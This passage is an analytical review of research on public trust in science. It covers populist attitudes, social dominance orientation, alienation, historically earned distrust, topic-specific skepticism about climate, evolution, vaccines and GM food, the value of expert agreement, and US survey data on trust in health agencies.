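Politicians can combine the two, as the British minister Michael Gove did when he said in 2016 that people "have had enough of experts." Voters can too. Mede and Schäfer cite the political scientist Eric Merkley, who found that people with populist political views were much more likely to mistrust experts.

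But someone can distrust politicians and still trust scientists. Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that countries with more trust in government also had more trust in scientists (a correlation of 0.14). They also did not detect lower trust in scientists in countries whose parties used more populist rhetoric. *Populist attitudes towards politics and science* compares the survey scales for the two attitudes and advises researchers to treat them as overlapping but different.

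### Measuring populist attitudes

The usual measure is the SciPop scale. *Populism towards science* describes how researchers tested 17 statements in two representative surveys and kept the eight that best identified populist attitudes and worked well in German, French and Italian. Respondents say how far they agree with each statement, from 1 to 5. The scale has four components, which these statements illustrate in paraphrase:

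- Ordinary people: they are good and honest.
- The academic elite: scientists are only out for themselves.
- Decisions about research: people like me should have a say in what scientists study.
- Truth: we should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies.

In the 68-country survey, a person's populism score was the lowest of her average scores on the four beliefs, because the definition requires all four at once. Suppose a patient with a rare disease scores 4.5 on ordinary people, 1.5 on the elite, 5 on decisions and 2 on truth. She wants researchers to study her disease, and she thinks well of them. Her four scores average 3.25, slightly on the populist side of the midpoint, but her populism score is 1.5.

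The rule fits the definition, but one careless answer or misunderstood question can determine the whole score. *Assessing the SciPop Scale across 68 Countries/Regions* found that treating the four components as signs of a single attitude predicted other attitudes better. The strict rule therefore seems better for deciding who counts as a populist than for predicting what people think about scientists.

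### How common it is, and how closely it goes with distrust

Cologna and colleagues report in their supplement an average populism score of 2.32 across the 68 countries, with a standard deviation of 0.91. A rough estimate from these figures is that one person in five leans toward agreement on all four components.

Scoring people by their lowest component makes populism look less common than averaging the components would. If people's four scores varied independently around 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.85, their lowest scores would average only about 2.3. The real scores are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller. Ranking countries by populism is also risky, because the scale does not work in quite the same way everywhere. It is safer for comparing men with women, or graduates with non-graduates.

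Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrustful minority can matter, and cite research in which 10% or 25% of a group was enough to change the majority's opinion. But the 10% figure comes from a computer model and the 25% figure from an online game in which players had to agree on a name for a picture, so neither is much evidence of how distrust of scientists spreads.

Populists trust scientists less, but the correlation is only −0.11, so differences in populism account for about 1% of the variation in trust. This is surprisingly little, since a low opinion of scientists is one of the populism scale's four components. The scoring rule may partly explain the weak correlation, because a person who thinks scientists are dishonest but has no faith in common sense gets a low score for both populism and trust.

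The link is weaker still in Cologna and colleagues' main regression. They compared people who had the same opinion of scientific methods, saw the same personal benefit in science and were equally willing to follow scientists' advice. Among such people, trust was only 0.022 points lower on the five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in populism. This comparison is probably too strict, because populists differ from other people largely in those same opinions.

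Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed the data with a method that allows for differences in how the trust questions work from country to country. In a similar regression, they found practically no link between populism and trust. But they could calculate comparable scores for only two of the four dimensions of trustworthiness. They had to leave out the other two, including integrity, which a populist would probably doubt first.

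Populism may matter more in some settings. *To Fund or Not to Fund?* (2025) found that American conservatives and science-related populists both had less trust in federal science agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health, and less enthusiasm for funding them. Populism was the stronger predictor. Worldwide, though, populism explains very little about why some people trust scientists less than others do.

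### A preference for hierarchy

Like populists, people high in social dominance orientation tend to trust scientists less. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups, in which "superior" groups dominate "inferior" ones. Populists, by contrast, resent an elite for standing above ordinary people.

Cologna and colleagues measured this preference with three questions. A person one standard deviation higher in social dominance orientation scored about a tenth of a point lower on the five-point trust scale (a coefficient of −0.098). The difference is small, but nearly three times the one for conservatism (−0.034), which the same regression took into account. Answers to the three questions were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.57 out of 1). With a perfect measure, the coefficient might have been about a third larger.

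Cologna and colleagues suggest that people who favor hierarchy may see universities as weakening it. Universities can help poor students enter well-paid professions, for example, and some academics study discrimination in order to reduce it. Someone who wants some groups to stay above others might therefore distrust scientists' aims without doubting their ability. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask whether people saw universities this way. People high in social dominance orientation might also expect less goodwill from others in general, in which case their distrust would have little to do with universities.

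Adding opinions about science to the regression reduced the coefficient to −0.014. Yang and Ma also found a clear link that was no longer significant once they added those opinions, and they conclude that the original finding is fragile. But if liking hierarchy leads people to think that science doesn't benefit them, and they distrust scientists as a result, controlling for that opinion will hide part of the effect. Both analyses support a modest link between social dominance orientation and distrust, but neither can show what causes it.

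If the proposed explanation is right, scientists who speak out against unjust hierarchies may seem more benevolent to some people but lose the trust of those who want to keep the hierarchies.

### Exclusion from scientific institutions

Gauchat, who traced the decline in American conservatives' confidence in science, has also proposed a more sympathetic explanation of distrust. In his alienation account, complex societies hand more and more decisions to institutions run by specialists. People with no part in those institutions lose control over decisions that affect them and come to distrust the specialists.

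*Alienation and Trust in Climate Scientists in the US*, a project to test this account, emphasizes that such distrust may be rational. Suppose two parents receive the same advice about a vaccine. One has a sister on the hospital's board, and the other knows nobody in medicine. If something goes wrong, the first can get the hospital to listen, while the second may get no answer. Trusting the doctor equally therefore exposes the second parent to more risk, and she might reasonably want more reassurance before she agrees.

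The second parent's lack of influence may give the hospital less reason to be careful with her, but it does not by itself make the doctor's advice less likely to be correct. Refusing the vaccine is also risky, since measles could harm her child too, and she may find it harder than the first parent to get him good treatment. She therefore has good reason to ask more questions, but less reason to reject the vaccine.

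Some indirect evidence supports the account. Druckman and colleagues found that members of groups that trust scientists less put more trust in scientists who resemble them. In the 68-country survey, people with higher incomes and people in cities trusted scientists slightly more than others. But these differences were tiny, and comparisons between countries count against the account. Trust in scientists was somewhat *higher* in countries with more income inequality, where we might expect more people to feel excluded.

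Cologna and colleagues suggest that people in unequal countries with corrupt governments may see scientists as a trustworthy alternative to other elites. They found only tentative support for this, because their test had little statistical power. If they are right, people can feel shut out of power without blaming scientists for it.

The new project would test the account more directly, by surveying about 22,000 Americans. In the *Preregistration* (2026), a plan published before the main survey began, the researchers distinguish four kinds of alienation:

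- Institutional: people feel that careers in climate research are open only to a privileged few.
- Social: they think climate scientists move in different circles from their own.
- Spatial: they think few climate scientists live or work nearby.
- Informational: they rarely come across information about climate change.

The researchers will check some of these feelings against facts, such as a person's income and the distance to the nearest college. They will also examine whether alienated people doubt climate scientists' benevolence, integrity and openness more than their competence, as the account predicts. When they published the plan on May 10, 2026, they had run only a 200-person pilot to look for technical problems. The results tables in the plan contain simulated numbers.

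Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation. The researchers measure spatial alienation partly by asking whether people agree that climate science has "no positive impact on my local area," and someone who already distrusts climate scientists may agree for that reason alone. Distance to the nearest college is better evidence of exclusion because distrust cannot change it, although people have some choice about where they live.

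### Distrust that scientists have earned

Some people distrust scientists because scientists have harmed people like them. In the 1840s the Alabama surgeon J. Marion Sims developed an operation by practicing on enslaved Black women without anesthesia. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis and falsely told them they were being treated for "bad blood."

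When the press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, Black Americans learned that they had good reason to be wary. In 2018 the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that older Black men saw doctors less often and died sooner after the exposure, and that the effects were larger for men living closer to Tuskegee. Cologna and colleagues say low trust is sometimes warranted and point to research linking unethical experiments on non-white people to lower participation in studies.

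This is a serious objection to treating all distrust as a problem for scientists to overcome. The Tuskegee doctors deserved no trust, and a campaign to make their patients more trusting would have done harm.

One reply is that earned distrust is more specific than populism. A Black patient who hesitates to join a drug trial because of Tuskegee distrusts medical researchers' intentions toward people like her. She can say what might reassure her, such as independent oversight or a doctor she knows. She doesn't have to believe that common sense is better than research. Withholding penicillin was so terrible because it worked, so her complaint relies on medical science. She might strongly agree that scientists are out for themselves but could still score low on the SciPop scale's truth component. The lowest-component rule would then keep her from counting as a populist.

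The reply separates the two ideas well, but it is harder to apply to people. Distrust can reasonably spread beyond the scientists who caused it. The Centers for Disease Control ran the Tuskegee study in its last years and now advises Americans on vaccines, so a patient who doubts that advice is not simply confusing one group of scientists with another. She also cannot easily find out how much the agency has changed. Some populist complaints also have a basis, since officials do sometimes ignore what local people know, as they did with the sheep farmers in Cumbria.

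How far past abuses justify distrust of today's scientists depends on whether they have similar motives and opportunities to do harm. The Tuskegee syphilis study is a good reason to ask who oversees a trial and whether participants can leave it, but a much weaker reason to refuse a vaccine that doctors also give their own children.

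## Why do people doubt science on one subject and accept it on another?

People who trust scientists on most subjects may still reject a particular finding. *A longitudinal study of attitudes toward evolution among undergraduates* surveyed students who belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Before their lessons on evolution, 55% chose the creationist account of human origins, but 74% disapproved of parents who do not vaccinate their children. Because these figures add up to 129%, at least 29% of the students must have held both views. A general distrust of scientists cannot explain this combination, because students who had it would have doubted vaccines too.

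The widest comparison of subjects is *Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries*, by Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues. They asked 5,973 people how much they agreed with four statements, one on each subject, such as "Vaccinations cause autism." Average skepticism, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.57 for genetically modified food, 2.74 for evolution, 2.45 for human-caused climate change and 1.86 for vaccines.

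The survey also measured faith in science with five statements, such as "Science is the most efficient means of attaining truth." This is closer to confidence in scientific methods than to trust in scientists, but it is the best general measure available for all four subjects. Participants in Turkey had more faith in science than those in any other country, yet they were more skeptical than average about vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food. Egyptians' skepticism averaged 5.77 for evolution and only 2.06 for climate change. The survey sampled only about 250 people per country, and two-thirds of participants were men, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Egypt's.

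### Climate change

Political ideology is the best predictor of doubt about climate change. The largest sample in *Not All Skepticism Is Equal* (Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee, 2017) was a representative survey of 1,430 Americans. With the other measures held constant, people one standard deviation more conservative were 0.26 standard deviations more skeptical, while people one standard deviation higher in faith in science were only 0.06 standard deviations less skeptical. In two small online studies, the corresponding figures were similar for conservatism (0.23 and 0.27) but inconsistent for faith in science (−0.34 and −0.11).

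The link with ideology is much weaker in most countries than in the United States. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, in *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations*, compared 25 nations and found the strongest and most consistent links in the United States. Rutjens and colleagues found the largest effects of conservatism there and in Canada.

Matthew Hornsey, who led the comparison, told DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Interests 'Coached' Conservatives to Reject Climate Science* (2018) that the link was obvious only in countries with high carbon emissions per person. He blames organized misinformation in those countries by the fossil fuel industry and its political allies. His explanation fits the evidence that party leaders divided Americans over climate change, but his survey did not measure misinformation. People in high-emission countries also have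 more to lose from cutting emissions, which could make conservatives there more doubtful even without misinformation.

Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which should have offended believers in free markets as much as limits on carbon do. Some chemical companies and politicians disputed the science, but Hornsey and colleagues point out that hardly any ordinary people joined them. Replacing the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans was a much smaller change for the public than giving up coal and oil, so the comparison does not show whether people doubt climate science mainly because of the campaign against it or because of what they would have to give up.

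Conspiracy belief helps explain climate skepticism in fewer countries than American debates suggest. Hornsey's team asked people about four famous conspiracy theories, including ones about the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Princess Diana. Belief in them was correlated with climate skepticism only in the United States and Singapore, according to DeSmog. One reason may be that some conspiracy theories about the climate support skepticism and others oppose it. The psychologist de Gourville, of the University of Kent, distinguishes "denialist" theories, in which scientists exaggerate warming, from "warmist" ones, in which powerful people suppress evidence of it. Denialist theories are more common on the political right, and warmist ones on the left.

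### Evolution

Religious orthodoxy is the best predictor of skepticism about evolution. Rutjens and colleagues measured it by asking people about two statements, one of them that God has been defined once and for all and cannot change. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with 0.36 points more skepticism about evolution, and the link appeared in 20 of the 24 countries. Calling oneself religious added almost another 0.4 points.

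Religious orthodoxy had no detectable effect of its own on doubts about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food, so orthodox believers do not seem to reject scientific findings indiscriminately. Evolution, unlike a measles vaccine, contradicts a literal reading of scripture. Rejecting evolution also has no practical consequences for most people, who can still take every medicine their doctor prescribes.

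Religion does not always produce the conflict. Among the Latter-day Saint students, 43% believed that humans had developed over millions of years under God's guidance. Someone who believes this can accept most of what biologists say about human ancestry without giving up her faith.

### Vaccines

Several traits predict doubts about vaccines, but none dominates as orthodoxy does for evolution. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018), in *The psychological roots of anti-vaccination attitudes*, surveyed 5,323 people in 24 countries in 2016. The strongest predictor was belief in the same four conspiracy theories, followed by reactance, a dislike of being told what to do. Disgust at blood and needles came third, and a preference for hierarchy and individual freedom fourth. Education and other demographics explained almost none of the variation in attitudes.

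None of the four conspiracy theories was about vaccines, so the link between believing them and doubting vaccines cannot arise merely from counting people who think drug companies hide vaccine dangers as conspiracy believers. Someone who thinks officials could hide a murder for decades will find it easier to believe they could hide a side effect. Reassurance from a health agency is then weak evidence to that person, because an agency hiding a side effect would offer the same reassurance.

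Spirituality also weakly predicted doubt about vaccines in the survey by Rutjens and colleagues, partly through lower faith in science. A person one point more spiritual had 0.232 points less faith in science, and each point less faith went with 0.095 points more skepticism. Multiplying the two gives 0.022 points of skepticism for each point of spirituality. Spirituality predicted another 0.066 points separately from faith in science, so about a quarter of the total link ran through this general attitude to science. The rest must have come from something more specific to vaccines, perhaps a preference for natural remedies.

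Before the pandemic, political conservatism was a weak predictor of vaccine skepticism. In the two online studies that measured both, Rutjens and colleagues found that conservatism did not significantly predict skepticism after they accounted for religion and morality. The overall link may be weak because different kinds of conservatism are associated with opposite views of vaccination. *Genesis or Evolution of Gender Differences* describes a 2013 American survey in which supporters of free markets were less favorable to vaccination, while people who were conservative in other ways were more favorable.

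Covid-19 made vaccines more political. *Trumpism, climate and COVID*, which analyzed a representative American survey from mid-2021, found that conservative ideology and support for Donald Trump's politics each made people more likely to reject both Covid-19 vaccines and climate science. But vaccine rejection was more common among younger people, women and poorer households, while climate rejection was more common among older people and unrelated to income. Openness to conspiracy theories was directly related to vaccine rejection, but it affected climate rejection mainly through support for Trump.

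Religious and political reasons for doubting science are hard to separate. *Psychosocial Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* cites research that found that, after accounting for political ideology, people who attended religious services more often were *more* likely to be vaccinated. Christian nationalism, the belief that the country should be officially or distinctively Christian, explained the lower vaccination rates that others had attributed to religion.

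Confidence in vaccines has also weakened outside the United States. Pearson reports that during the pandemic, people in 52 of 55 countries came to see childhood vaccines as less important. In Edelman's 16-country survey from 2026, 70% of people believed at least one false or unproven health claim. The claims included that the risks of childhood vaccines outweigh the benefits and that taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism.

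The 70% figure is easy to misunderstand, because the share who believe *at least one* claim grows with the number of claims. Suppose a survey offers six, and each convinces 18% of people independently. The share who believe at least one is

1 − 0.82⁶ = 70%,

even though 82% reject each claim. In practice the same people often believe several, so the real shares may be higher. Either way, it does not follow that 70% doubt vaccines.

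### Genetically modified food

The public disagrees with scientists more about genetically modified food than about the other three subjects. Rutjens and colleagues cite a 2015 Pew survey in which 88% of scientists and 37% of the American public said such food was safe to eat.

One explanation is moral disgust. In 2016 the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed genetic modification of food, and that 71% of these opponents wanted to ban it whatever the risks and benefits. These "absolute" opponents were more easily disgusted in general and felt more disgust at the thought of eating modified food. Among people with similar views of the risks and benefits, those who felt more disgust were more likely to support legal restrictions. On this account, many people object to moving genes between species because they see it as a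 violation of nature, and safety data do not address that objection.

Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2017 that the evidence for disgust depended on how the researchers had measured it. People who score high on the usual disgust questionnaire also tend to be fearful, and people often say "disgusted" when they mean alarmed or upset. Fear might therefore explain the opposition as well as disgust does, or better. This matters because a frightened person might accept good evidence of safety. The 71% may also include people who could not imagine any real benefit and would reconsider if they saw one.

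The 24-country survey supports the idea that concern about naturalness plays a role, but it doesn't show which emotion lies behind that concern. Its questions on moral purity included whether people would call some acts wrong because they are unnatural. Each extra point on purity was associated with 0.17 points more skepticism about genetically modified food, twice the figure for vaccines. The smaller American study that tested this did not find a statistically significant link with purity.

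Knowledge also matters more for attitudes to genetically modified food than for attitudes to climate change. In the 24 countries, each extra correct answer on an eight-question science quiz was associated with 0.20 points less skepticism about modified food, a stronger link than Allum and colleagues found in older national surveys. The link did not appear everywhere. The French were the most skeptical, but neither their quiz scores nor anything else in the survey predicted which of them were skeptical. In Israel, people who knew more science were more skeptical.

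The overconfidence that Fernbach found among strong opponents also appears in Britain. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, a representative survey of British adults, found that people with strongly negative attitudes to genetics and people with strongly positive ones both felt they understood it well, but only the most positive were right.

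### What the four subjects have in common

For each doubt, the table compares the strongest predictor with faith in science, using coefficients from the 24-country survey. Each figure is the predicted change in skepticism, on the seven-point scale, between the lowest and highest possible scores on that measure.

| Subject | Strongest predictor | Its effect | Effect of faith in science |
|---|---|---|---|
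| Climate change | Political conservatism | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Evolution | Religious orthodoxy | +2.1 | −1.6 |
| Vaccines | Science quiz score* | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Modified food | Science quiz score | −1.6 | −1.4 |

*The survey did not measure conspiracy belief, the strongest predictor in Hornsey's vaccine study.

Few people get every quiz question wrong, so the table exaggerates the importance of knowledge. But faith in science reduced skepticism on every subject, and it was never the factor with the largest effect. Plausibly, people start from their general trust in science and move toward doubt if a finding threatens their identity, a moral conviction or their way of life.

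Suppose a woman scores two points higher than her neighbor on faith in science and four points higher on religious orthodoxy. Her greater faith in science lowers her expected skepticism about evolution by 0.5 points, but her orthodoxy raises it by 1.4, so she should be 0.9 points more skeptical than her neighbor. Orthodoxy has no detectable effect on skepticism about climate change, so she should be about 0.3 points less skeptical on that subject. A pollster who asked only about evolution would wrongly conclude that she trusts science less than her neighbor does.

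Hornsey and his colleague Kelly Fielding describe the threats as "attitude roots," the fears, identities and worldviews that underlie the arguments people give. A father who faints at the sight of needles may object to vaccine ingredients, and correcting him about the ingredients won't remove his fear. If the theory is right, findings that threaten nobody should meet little resistance. Rutjens and colleagues found some support for this in a pilot study, where neither politics nor religion predicted whether people accepted that HIV causes AIDS or that smoking causes lung cancer.

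The theory is also hard to disprove, because a researcher can think of some value that almost any rejected finding threatens. The ozone case shows that a threat does not always produce a movement. Some doubts need no motive, since someone who grew up hearing that God made humans in their present form may doubt biologists because of that belief alone.

Distrust of particular interests can have opposite effects on different subjects. In the 24 countries, people who thought companies corrupt science were more skeptical about genetically modified food but less skeptical about climate change. Those who thought governments corrupt it were more skeptical about climate change but not about genetically modified food. Both groups were apparently asking who would gain if they believed a finding, much as Goldman recommends.

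### How much a general trust score can predict

In the two online American studies, faith in science had a correlation of −0.30 with vaccine skepticism, which accounts for 9% of the variation between people. Suppose a researcher uses faith in science to guess whether someone is more or less skeptical about vaccines than the typical person. If both measures follow a bell curve, she will be right with probability

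½ + arcsin(0.30)/π = 0.60.

The correlation between faith in science and scepticism about climate change ranged from −0.08 in the representative survey to −0.40 in one of the online studies. This means that someone who guessed which of two people was more sceptical by picking the one with less faith in science would be right between 53% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 53% figure is probably too low, because the representative survey measured faith in science with only two questions.

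Doubt on one subject does not reliably predict doubt on another either. In one online study, skepticism about vaccines correlated at 0.58 with skepticism about modified food. But in the representative survey, people who were more skeptical about climate change were less skeptical about modified crops (−0.30). That survey asked how dangerous each was for the environment, so people who worry about the environment in general would have rated both as dangerous, which counts as accepting the science on climate change and doubting it on modified crops.

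Clulow and Reiner (2024), in *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics*, found that distrust of scientists was an important predictor of doubting either climate change or vaccines, but a significantly weaker predictor of doubting both. Their data came from eight countries in February 2021. People who doubted both tended to distrust social institutions generally and to lean to the right. Improving scientists' reputation might therefore have the least effect on people who doubt both.

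Trust in the scientists who study a subject should predict people's beliefs about that subject better than trust in scientists in general. *Alienation and Trust in Climate Scientists in the US* cites a 2025 study by Ghasemi and colleagues, which found that people in the United States and elsewhere trust climate scientists less than scientists in general. But trust in a subject's scientists and belief about the subject can be too similar for either to explain much about the other. In 2022, 24% of Americans agreed that climate change is a hoax and that the scientists who promote it are lying. Their distrust of climate scientists is almost the same opinion as their disbelief in climate change.

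## Do people trust individual scientists or the institutions behind them?

A parent who follows her pediatrician's advice about a vaccine also relies on the teams that ran the trials, the journals that published them, and the agencies and medical associations that drew up the vaccination schedule, because the pediatrician didn't test the vaccine himself. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* distinguishes trust in scientists, trust in scientific methods, and trust in institutions, meaning organizations and networks with shared norms and standard ways of making decisions. Surveys suggest that people distinguish these three kinds of trust to some extent, and that they also distinguish an institution from whoever runs it.

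### Why the process might deserve trust

Many sociologists and philosophers think science deserves trust because of how scientists work together, whatever the character of each scientist. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, gave the classic account. He thought scientists held each other to four norms:

- Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, regardless of the race, nationality or religion of whoever made it.
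- Communism means treating findings as common property, so a scientist who keeps a discovery secret does wrong.
- Disinterestedness means working for the common enterprise rather than for private gain.
- Organized skepticism means examining claims critically before accepting them.

Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton saw disinterestedness as a feature of the institution, not a trait of individual scientists. On this view, people need not believe that scientists are unusually selfless to trust them. Merton observed that a scientist owns only the credit for her discovery. To get that credit she must publish, which lets rivals look for her mistakes.

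Scientists often break these norms. After 93 German scientists and scholars signed a nationalist manifesto in 1914, scientists on both sides of the war accused enemy colleagues of bias and incompetence. Merton replied that the accusations confirmed the norm of universalism, because national bias is a fault only if scientists are supposed to be impartial. The accusations may show that scientists believe in the norm, but the parent needs scientists to follow it too.

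In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino asked what a community must do to deserve belief. She argued that all scientists have assumptions they don't notice, so they need critics who don't share them. A community is objective to the extent that it has places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and some shared standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must also change their views in response to criticism and give qualified critics a hearing whatever their status.

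The historian Naomi Oreskes built on this work in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), arguing that no single method guarantees the truth and that a consensus deserves trust when diverse experts have reached it through open criticism. One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Boston physician who claimed in 1873, based on a handful of patients, that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practicing medicine, collected data from many more women and disputed his conclusion.

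Peer review and replication are organized forms of this kind of criticism. In peer review, a journal asks other experts to look for errors in a paper before publishing it. In a replication, researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result. Cases of fraud show that both sometimes fail, so the argument supports trust only where the criticism actually happens.

### When agreement is evidence

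Agreement among experts counts for more if they reached their views at least partly independently, as Goldman pointed out. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. A majority of three independent experts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If five people judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if all five copy one source that is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right only 80% of the time, and adding more copiers doesn't help. If they copy the source on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right about 87% of the time.

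The difference is even larger when everyone agrees. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are 1,024 to 1 when it comes from five independent experts, but only 4 to 1 when it comes from five copiers.

Real scientists are never fully independent, because they learn from the same textbooks and use each other's data. But a scientist who starts from a colleague's paper can still add evidence if she would have objected to a mistake in it. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct paper and half of the wrong ones. If 80% of papers are correct to begin with, the share among those she approves is

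0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 89%.

A reviewer who approves everything leaves the share at 80%.

Asking more experts also makes the majority opinion less reliable if each expert is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five independent experts is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. A prejudice common in a profession could make its members wrong this often. This is one reason Longino and Oreskes want critics with different backgrounds, since people who differ in training, funding and outlook are less likely to make the same mistakes.

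### What a layperson can check online

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that ordinary citizens can judge whether a trustworthy consensus exists. She assumed they had no more than a high-school education, a web browser and the first few results of a simple search.

Anderson ranked expertise on an eight-step ladder, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field in question. A physicist commenting on climate science ranks fairly low. Under Anderson's criteria, a layperson judges scientists' honesty by looking for conflicts of interest, past fraud and misleading quotations, and judges whether they form opinions responsibly by checking that they submit their work to peer review and answer their critics.

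A layperson can check whether someone answers criticism, even without knowing the subject. For example, a man who rejects evolution may insist that no fossils link one species to another, then repeat the claim after a paleontologist lists a series of fossils between four-legged land animals and modern whales. This test identifies only people who ignore criticism, though. Anderson concedes that the man would pass if he replied, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles.

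Laypeople can check whether experts agree by looking for reviews of the research, surveys of experts, and statements by bodies such as national academies of science. Anderson tried this on climate change, starting from Wikipedia. She soon found a survey of published papers in which 75% accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She also found a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatures. Only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and when *Scientific American* sampled 30 of those, it found one active researcher.

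This is a convincing demonstration, but climate change was a favorable case because the field was large and experts had largely settled the question. Anderson advises suspending judgment until there is a consensus, which does not help a parent who must decide about a new vaccine this week. Counting endorsements also does not show how independent they are, since several academies may endorse a finding after reading the same report. Someone who distrusts scientific institutions is also unlikely to accept a national academy's judgment.

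Anderson admits that many people who could make these checks do not. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed most scientists thought the planet was warming fell from 65% to 50%, even as scientists became more certain. She blames misleading news coverage, too little contact between people who disagree, and people's habit of judging experts by whether they like the experts' conclusions.

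Anderson describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that illustrates this habit. The researchers showed people photographs and strong academic credentials for supposed authors on climate science, and varied what the authors said about warming.

| Author's position on warming | Egalitarian communitarians who called him an expert | Hierarchical individualists who called him an expert |
|---|---|---|
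| High risk | 89% | 23% |
| Low risk | 51% | 86% |

If people decide who is an expert in this way, they will also disagree about whether experts agree.

### Trusting methods but not institutions

People can trust scientific methods without having much trust in scientists. In the 68-country survey, Cologna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.473 between the two kinds of trust. If both follow a bell curve, about 66% of people with above-average trust in scientific methods also have above-average trust in scientists.

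Some of the gap may come from imprecise measurement, since careless answers and misread questions weaken correlations. If the measure of trust in methods had a reliability of 0.6 out of 1, and the trust scale its reported 0.93, the underlying correlation would be

0.473 / √(0.6 × 0.93) = 0.63.

That is still far enough below 1 to suggest two related but different attitudes.

*A science confidence gap* (Achterberg, De Koster and van der Waal, 2017) compared trust in scientific methods and principles with trust in scientific institutions, using a representative 2014 survey of 2,006 Americans. Some people had great trust in the methods and principles but distrusted the institutions. This gap was larger among less educated people.

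The data supported an explanation based on anomie, a feeling that society has lost its order and shared meaning. Less educated people felt this more, and people who felt it more had less trust in scientific institutions but *more* trust in scientific methods. Perhaps they want reliable rules for finding the truth but doubt that the people in charge follow them. A single survey cannot show whether anomie causes either attitude. The data did not support another possible explanation, that modern societies teach people to question all authority, including that of science.

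Like the writers on the Finnish websites, such people may want universities to follow scientific methods more strictly. Explaining those methods would not address their complaint, because they already accept the methods.

The gap between trust in scientists and trust in institutions isn't universal. IO+'s *Trust in Dutch science is growing but division is increasing* reports that people in the Netherlands have a great deal of confidence in science as an institution, in its methods and in scientists. They have little confidence in others who use the research, and only 19% trust the conclusions journalists draw from scientific publications.

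### Where people meet the system

Few people visit a laboratory or an agency, so the British sociologist Anthony Giddens paid attention to the moments when they meet someone who represents one. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he used the term "abstract systems" for arrangements such as medicine, aviation and money, which people rely on without understanding how they work. He called the places where laypeople meet the doctors, flight attendants and others who represent these systems "access points".

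Giddens thought airline passengers trust air travel rather than a particular crew. But the crew's calm cheerfulness probably reassures them as much as safety statistics do. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, partly because patients would trust hospitals less if they knew about every mistake in the operating room. Access points, where people meet a system's representatives, are risky for the system because one bad encounter can damage trust in all of it. For example, someone who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may stop buying shares altogether.

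People can rarely leave such a system completely. Giddens gives the example of people who drink bottled water because they distrust fluoride in the public supply, but still use the tap for everything else. Continued use is poor evidence of trust because people may have no practical alternative.

His account suggests why a doctor's manner matters for vaccines. If a pediatrician brushes off a parent's questions, the parent may also come to doubt the people who wrote the vaccine schedule. But manner is a weak sign of reliability. A flight attendant's smile, for example, is no evidence that the engines work. People who judge by manner can therefore trust too much or too little.

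### An agency and its leaders

Recent American surveys show how trust in an institution can change when it gets new leaders. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine critic, became health secretary in February 2025. He oversees the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and vaccines, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recommends who should be vaccinated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that the share of Americans confident that these agencies provide trustworthy public health information fell from 74–76% in February 2024 to 67% a year later and 60–62% in February 2026.

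The last of these surveys put similar questions to 1,650 adults about other sources.

| Source of public health information | Confident, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider | 86% |
| American Heart Association | 82% |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 77% |
| American Medical Association | 73% |
| Career scientists at federal health agencies | 67% |
| FDA | 62% |
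| NIH | 62% |
| CDC | 60% |
| Leaders of federal health agencies | 43% |

At least 24% of Americans must have had confidence in the agencies' career scientists but not in their leaders. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the center's director, told Scientific American that people seem to have noticed from the news that the scientists and the leaders might give different advice. The wording may have contributed to the gap, since asking about "career scientists" and "leaders" in the same survey invites people to compare them, but 24 points is probably too large a gap to come from wording alone.

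People seem to blame the agencies' leaders most, but they also seem to trust the staff somewhat less than before. Confidence in career scientists was 67% in 2026, lower than confidence in the agencies themselves had been in 2024. If people trusted the scientists at least as much as the agencies in 2024, confidence in the scientists has fallen too.

Confidence in Kennedy himself was 38% in February 2026, unchanged from early 2025, so the agencies' later losses can't be due to people thinking less of him. More likely, people increasingly saw the agencies' advice as his. In December 2025, for example, the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. Confidence in the CDC reached its lower level that month, but so did confidence in the FDA, so the vaccine decision probably doesn't explain the losses alone.

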